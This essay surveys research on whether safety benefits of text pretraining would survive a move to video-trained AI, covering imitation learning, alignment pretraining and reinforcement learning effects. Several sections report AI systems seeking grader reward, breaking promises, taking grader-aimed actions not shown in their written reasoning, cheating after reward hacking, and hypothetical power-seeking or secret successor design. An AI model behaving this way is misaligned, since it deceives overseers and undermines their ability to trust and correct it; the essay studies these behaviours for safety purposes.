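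*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes from a mathematical analysis that very mild errors in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred preferences. More footage of the same kind would not necessarily help, because the rival explanations of Ahmed's behaviour make different predictions mainly in situations the footage does not show. Filming people who believe they are alone would help more. So would asking them what they think is right, but their answers would reintroduce language.

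### The safety case for copying people

If cost functions are this hard to write, it may be safer to have machines copy people. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator towards accuracy. The argument doesn't depend on language, so it would apply equally to a system that had learned from video, as long as it had learned to produce human actions accurately.

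One of the six objections Cohen and Hutter answer is that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a person would", so a network might learn the simpler rule and pursue the goal by seizing power. They reply that the network has to fit all of its data, and that even the most careful human work looks nothing like taking over the world to ensure success.

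Another objection is that people make plans, so a network that imitates them well must contain something that can plan, and that part might start to pursue goals of its own. The reply is that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. If the network simulates someone planning to order parts by email, no email goes out unless the network's final output sends it, and training has shaped that output to match what a person would do.

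These replies are persuasive for a system that only imitates, in situations like those in its data. They are weaker for situations that no person has been in. No video shows a person who can make a million copies of himself, so an imitator with that ability has to extrapolate, and some people in history have handled great power badly. The argument also concerns extinction, so it does not rule out rudeness. The policy from the ice-cream shop, for example, still pushes in 5 times in 100.

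Byrnes agrees that imitators are not ruthless by default, because the people they copy mostly aren't. But in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that imitation will not remain the main source of ability. If systems continue to rely on it, he thinks they cannot go far beyond human knowledge and a different kind of AI will eventually replace them. Otherwise, developers will get past that limit by having the systems search for whatever works. In both cases, he expects the more capable AI to be ruthless because it relies on such a search. A language model that made great discoveries would therefore not refute him, since he would attribute them to training that rewards results.

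How much of the imitation survives depends on how strongly developers optimise for something else. Suppose they reward the ice-cream robot for short waits but also penalise it for departing from the policy it learned by copying customers, $\pi_0$. The best compromise gives each action $a$ a probability of

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{-m(a)/\beta}$$

where $m(a)$ is the waiting time and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 7$, the robot pushes in about 13% of the time, up from 5%. With $\beta = 1$, it does so 98% of the time. A strong penalty therefore preserves most of the customers' manners, at least in familiar situations. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that such penalties can stop being reliable when an advanced agent is held close to a model that only predicts what a trusted person would do.

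One commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that a system built on imitation might keep human-like goals as it became more capable. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box and have to develop new sciences. He argues that they could succeed only if some process kept the new ideas that achieve results, and that the influence of the original human data would gradually fade.

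The thought experiment shows how human habits could disappear, but not that they must. People have searched for what works for thousands of years, and most are still kind to their friends. Byrnes attributes this to social drives that every generation is born with. Machines would need a substitute, such as continued training on human conduct or an objective that rewards decency directly, and outside his sealed box developers could provide one.

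## Which safety benefits of learning from text would survive a move to video

Byrnes expects human influence on AI to fade as developers optimise for results. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, thinks this influence may have made today's systems safer than the alternatives. In July 2026, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reported that he thinks models trained on vast amounts of human writing seem to inherit its approximation of human values. He called the result "fairly close to something you can tweak to be honest and helpful and harmless".

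Marblestone was comparing language models with systems that learn mainly by trial and error. The article's example is a boat-racing game in which OpenAI's agents collected points by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. Video differs because people made most of the footage and appear in much of it. Whether his argument applies to video depends on what "human values" includes. Training on text gives a language model at least five things that matter for safety, and video could supply some of them. In the table, "wordless" means without speech or legible writing.

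| Benefit | What supplies it in a language model | Wordless video | Video with speech | Video plus text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping what a person means | Writing that states goals and motives | Partly, from what people do | Yes, if the model learns the words | Yes |
| Human-like default behaviour | Imitation pretraining | Only if engineers add imitation of movements | The same, plus human-like talk if the model generates speech | Yes for what it writes; its movements still need imitation |
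| Taking instructions in words | Pretraining, then examples of instructions and good responses | No | Possibly, with further training | Yes |
| Reasoning people can read | Written explanations, then practice at solving problems in words | No, though it can show predicted scenes | Possibly, as speech | Yes, if the system reasons in words |
| Exposure to written ideals | Laws, moral arguments, stories and documents about AI | No | Some, when people read or discuss them | Yes |

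### People write text, but cameras record video

Sergey Levine, a roboticist who co-founded the company Physical Intelligence, gives a reason to expect less from video. In his essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), he suggests that language models may acquire their abilities "by observing the human mind and copying its function", rather than by learning about the world as people do. A person who writes "the floor is slippery, so walk round it" has already looked at the scene, noticed the hazard and decided what to do about it. A model that learns to predict the sentence can copy the result without working any of this out from pixels. Levine thinks this explains why video prediction had not produced the same abilities as text prediction. One reader's notes on the essay, *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, point out that people generate most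 text, whereas cameras generate video.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Levine described a camera pointed out of a window at clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A model trained on this video could improve its predictions by learning how people behave in crowds or by learning about the ice particles in the clouds, and it could spend a very long time on one without getting to the other. Text already favours what people care about, because that is what they write about. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) similarly argues that language models mimic the human model of the world, not the world itself. It cites an estimate that people's senses take in about a billion bits a second, while their behaviour expresses about 10.

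This contrast works well for security camera footage but much less well for a recorded lecture. A camera and microphone record the lecture, but the lecturer chose every word, drew the diagram and decided where to point. A transcript of the soundtrack would be ordinary text. Speech probably fills at least half the playing time of random web video, so footage like this is common.

The words are still a tiny part of the recording. In a ten-minute cooking lesson, a cook who speaks 150 words a minute says 1,500 words, or about 2,000 tokens. At V-JEPA 2's usual frame rate and resolution, the same ten minutes contain about 307,000 image patches. If a model had to predict both, with every patch and token weighted equally, the words would make up less than 1% of its task. Footage of people explaining things can preserve much of what Levine values in text, provided developers train on the soundtrack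 and choose to give the words more weight.

Levine's own remedy is to give the model a task. He compares a video model to someone who spends a year watching recordings of different sports and only then finds out that she has to play tennis. If she had known from the start, she would have known what to watch for, and a robot's task could focus its learning in the same way. This helps less with safety, because the robot learns mainly what the task requires. Training a robot to clear tables rewards it for learning where the cups are, but not for learning that someone is saving the last biscuit for her son.

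### Working out what someone wants

To help a person, a system has to work out what she is trying to do. Suppose a household robot sees a woman carrying chairs out of the dining room. She may want to wash the floor (goal $A$) or make room for dancing (goal $B$). After the robot has seen the footage $v$, the odds between the two goals are

$$\frac{P(A \mid v)}{P(B \mid v)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(v \mid A)}{P(v \mid B)}$$

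The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two goals predict the footage. If she would carry the chairs the same way for either goal, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A thousand more clips of the same kind would multiply the odds by $1^{1000}$, which is still 1. A better video model would not help, because the movements contain no information about which goal she has.

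Then the woman says, "This floor is filthy." Suppose people make a remark like this one time in 20 when they are about to wash a floor, but only one time in 1,000 when they are about to dance. The likelihood ratio is then 50. If the two goals were equally likely before she spoke, the probability that she wants to wash the floor rises to 98%, and the robot can fetch the mop.

Silent footage could also settle the question if it ran long enough to show her picking up a mop. But a sentence can describe situations that haven't happened yet. "Leave the chairs if the baby's asleep" takes two seconds to say, whereas a robot that learned only by watching would have to see what she did during several naps.

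The robot can use such sentences only if it has learned which remarks go with which goals. Text is full of examples, because novelists, journalists and people asking for advice often explain why someone did something. Video with speech also has many, since people often say what they are about to do and then do it on camera, but the model would first have to learn the words from sound, which takes far more computing than learning them from text. Wordless video has no remarks, but a model trained on it could still learn something about what people want, because faces and posture reveal some of it and V-JEPA 2's features partly match human judgements of social scenes.

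### Human-like concepts and human-like defaults

As Byrnes argues, a planner would not acquire human-like defaults just by predicting scenes. A policy trained to imitate people on video might learn to hand over a knife handle first, because a robot can copy that movement. Keeping a secret would be much harder to learn, because it consists mostly of not saying something.

Learning from text may give a model useful concepts that remain even if later training changes its defaults. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, argued in a December 2025 talk that pretraining on human content makes human-like concepts available to shape an AI's motives. He contrasts this with evolution, which selected animals for passing on their genes even though they had no concept of genetic fitness to adopt as a goal. By contrast, a developer who rewards honest answers is training a network that probably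 already has a concept of honesty. A model trained on wordless video might have concepts of cups, falling and perhaps anger, but its concept of honesty would probably be poor, because a lie and a true statement can look identical without the words.

Carlsmith still finds it plausible that AIs trained on human text will end up with strange motives. He shows part of an OpenAI model's reasoning about whether to cheat on a task, which keeps repeating the phrase "they parted illusions". But he denies that strange motives must lead to disaster. An AI might behave oddly in some unfamiliar situations but not in the ones that matter, or it might behave oddly without trying to seize power. He thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions in safe ways rather than AIs with values good enough to run the universe.

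This argument also makes the loss of human-like defaults less alarming. A video-trained robot with no human-like motives could still be safe if it did what people asked and let them correct it or switch it off. But people would need a way to tell it what they wanted, so the ability to follow instructions matters more under Carlsmith's approach.

### Instructions in words and reasoning people can read

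Physical Intelligence built its robot model π0 on Gemma, one of Google's language models. Levine describes π0 as a language model with a vision encoder and a motor component attached. If someone tells the robot to clean up the kitchen, the model can first write out intermediate steps that a supervisor can read, such as picking up a dish and then a sponge. The motor component then turns the steps into movements. The robot can follow spoken or typed requests because Gemma learned from text.

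V-JEPA 2's robot gets its goals from photographs, which cannot express everything a sentence can. A photograph of a tidy nursery shows where the toys belong, but not that the robot should avoid waking the baby. Developers could attach a language model to turn requests into goals, but that would bring text back into the system, and the goals would still omit any part of a request that their format cannot represent.

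A model trained on video with sound could learn some of this ability from speech. It would hear many people ask for the salt and then see someone pass it, so it could learn what the request means. It could then predict that people usually comply, but engineers would still have to train the robot to comply.

Reasoning is harder to replace. For each candidate movement, V-JEPA 2's planner produces about 360,000 numbers that describe the scene it predicts. Engineers could train another network to turn these numbers into a picture, so a supervisor could see that the planned movement ends with the robot holding a cup. The picture would not show whether the system had classified the cup as abandoned or had ignored its owner. But engineers write the planner's cost function themselves and can look up exactly what it penalises, which is an advantage over a language model, whose goals nobody can look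 up.

Written reasoning can also leave out important information. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined two versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from partway through its training, for signs that they were trying to please the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's answers. In tests designed to bring this out, the models reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, therefore, a model took such an action without revealing it in its written reasoning. A supervisor who reads the reasoning will catch many problems of this kind, but not all.

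### Examples of well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether writing about AI affects how a language model behaves. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, trained on about 550 billion tokens, mostly web text. The models differed only in what their training text contained about AI:

- The first learned from ordinary text.
- For the second, the team filtered out most writing about AI, including stories about evil machines.
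- The third learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs that behaved badly. These made up about 1% of the total.
- The fourth received the same proportion of documents about AIs that behaved well.

The synthetic documents included news stories, research papers and film plots. Each described an AI making an important choice and explained why it rejected the alternative. The team then told the models that they were AI assistants and gave them 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. The team had written documents to match 2,671 of the questions but not the other 1,503, which tested whether any effect carried over. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action.

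| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Misaligned choices also fell on the held-out questions, from 40% to 6%, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than the right answers to particular questions. The effect lasted after the team gave the models the same further training, of the kind developers use to turn a language model into a helpful assistant. When the models were then prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Adding the examples only in the last tenth of the original training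 gave most of the benefit.

The model chose between two written actions, so its answers do not show what it would do if it could really design a successor. But the experiment is strong evidence that examples in the training text can change a model's stated choices, because the team controlled everything else in the text.

Ordinary footage has no obvious equivalent to these documents. In them, the one making the choice is an AI, and the test prompt describes the model as an AI too, so the model can apply what it learned to itself. V-JEPA 2 has no such description of itself, and its encoder processes a well-behaved robot on film like any other moving object. Much good behaviour by an AI is also invisible. For example, an AI that decides against copying itself to another computer looks the same as one that never considered it.

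Developers could stage or generate suitable scenes, such as a robot returning a dropped wallet. They would need 10,000 hours of such scenes to make up 1% of a million hours of video. A policy that learned to copy the robot's movements might then return wallets. But a silent scene would not explain why the robot returned the wallet or what it should do if two people claimed it. A voice-over could explain both, but only to a model that understood speech.

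Written ideals have the same advantage. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that Anthropic uses a "constitution", a document that sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have. A document can state a principle for situations that nobody has acted out, while footage of people following the principle shows only how they applied it in particular cases.

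A model trained only on wordless video would not see the examples of AI in text, good or bad. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, removing most writing about AI from the training data reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, so on balance the ordinary writing about AI seems to have done harm. But the filtered model still learned from everything else people had written, so the result is weak evidence about a model that has read nothing.

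### Training on text and video together

All these losses depend on a successor to language models giving up text, which it may not have to do. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), including LeCun and Rabbat of AMI Labs, trained networks from scratch to predict both text and video. The networks learned to predict the next token of text and to remove noise that had been added to the features of the next video frame.

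The team compared a network trained on 520 billion tokens of text with others trained on the same amount of text plus about as much visual data. For one of these, the visual data was video without captions. The team measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. On new web text, the network that also learned from video did as well as the text-only one, or slightly better. It did slightly worse on a separate collection of notes that differed more from the training text.

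Captioned images worsened text prediction more than uncaptioned video did. Tong and colleagues suspect this is because captions differ from ordinary prose. Even the uncaptioned visual input was influenced by language, since the networks normally received frames through SigLIP 2, an encoder trained with captions. But text prediction was about equally good when the team used other encoders or raw pixels.

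These networks could serve as world models too. In a navigation test, the team gave a network the current view and an action written as text, and it predicted the next view. The network learned to do this mainly from general training on data such as video rather than from recordings made for navigation.

The experiment shows that a developer can add video to a language model's training with little loss of language ability. The video was in addition to the text, so training required more computing. The networks were also small, with 2.3 billion parameters. Still, an engineer who wants a world model has no obvious technical reason to leave text out.

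However, keeping the text does not ensure that it guides the system's choices. A network trained on text and video could output, when prompted, that it is rude to take a cup a guest is still using. But a planner that uses the network only to match a photograph of a cleared table would take the cup anyway. Perplexity would not reveal this problem because it measures only how well the network predicts text.

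Training can also produce a system that ignores language it receives directly, as it did with Xie and Alanwar's robot policies. Developers who want the text to matter therefore have to give it a role in choosing actions, for example by having the text-trained part propose plans, veto them or help score them. To test this, they could leave the table unchanged and add the sentence "She's still drinking that." If the robot takes the cup as before, the language is not guiding that choice.

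### What reinforcement learning does to these benefits

Language models have a similar problem. Developers now follow pretraining with large amounts of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior scores well on tasks such as writing code. A fair comparison would therefore be between a video-trained successor and a language model that has had this further training. Using a freshly pretrained model instead would make learning from text look safer than it is in practice.

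The main experiment in Højmark and colleagues' study tested how reinforcement learning had changed o3. A model that does what its developers want and a model that tries to please the grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. As with the woman moving chairs, seeing more examples of the same behaviour doesn't help distinguish the two. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed by training two copies of it, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

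| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 points. The late version could evidently still recognise a promise, since it kept 91% of them when the documents said honesty would earn a reward. It had the human concept of a promise, but its beliefs about the grader largely determined whether it kept one. These versions had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others.

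Researchers have begun to explain why this happens. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study when training favours reasoning about the reward over habits that happen to earn it. The hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Writing tidy code helps only with coding tasks, while working out what the grader rewards helps with almost every task, so training strengthens it more often. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough.

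Human-like habits can also weaken without anyone penalising them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows in a small simulation that a trait that the reward ignores still becomes more common if it tends to occur with high reward, and less common if it tends to occur with low reward. Suppose half of a model's answers include an honest note about what it left unfinished. If the grader ignores the notes but happens to pass 40% of the answers with one and 60% of those without, only 40% of the passing answers contain a note. Training on the passing answers would then make the notes rarer.

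In the same simulation, a trait that appears in none of a model's outputs cannot spread, however much reward it would earn. Pretraining on text gives a model many human habits, such as admitting mistakes and asking before taking something, which reinforcement learning can later strengthen or weaken. A planner trained on wordless video would not produce any of these in words, so developers would have to introduce them some other way. In *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, Geodesic, the research group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, is examining how the tendencies a language model has before heavy reinforcement learning affect the result, including a rich-get-richer effect.

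Reinforcement learning does not necessarily erase what a model learned from text. In an August 2026 experiment described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, so that the model learned to cheat. It also cheated on other graded tasks. But it still refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, and it did no worse than the normal version on safety tests unrelated to hacking or grading. It would do harmful things, however, if the prompt said that it was being graded and a grader was clearly visible.

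Developers can also use reinforcement learning to strengthen good behavior. According to The Decoder, OpenAI researchers added a small number of realistic conversations to a model's usual reinforcement learning and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, which covered behaviors such as deception, flattery and cheating for reward. Training on health conversations alone also improved scores on tests unrelated to health. The method requires a model that can already hold a conversation, so developers could not use it in this form on a robot trained only on silent video.
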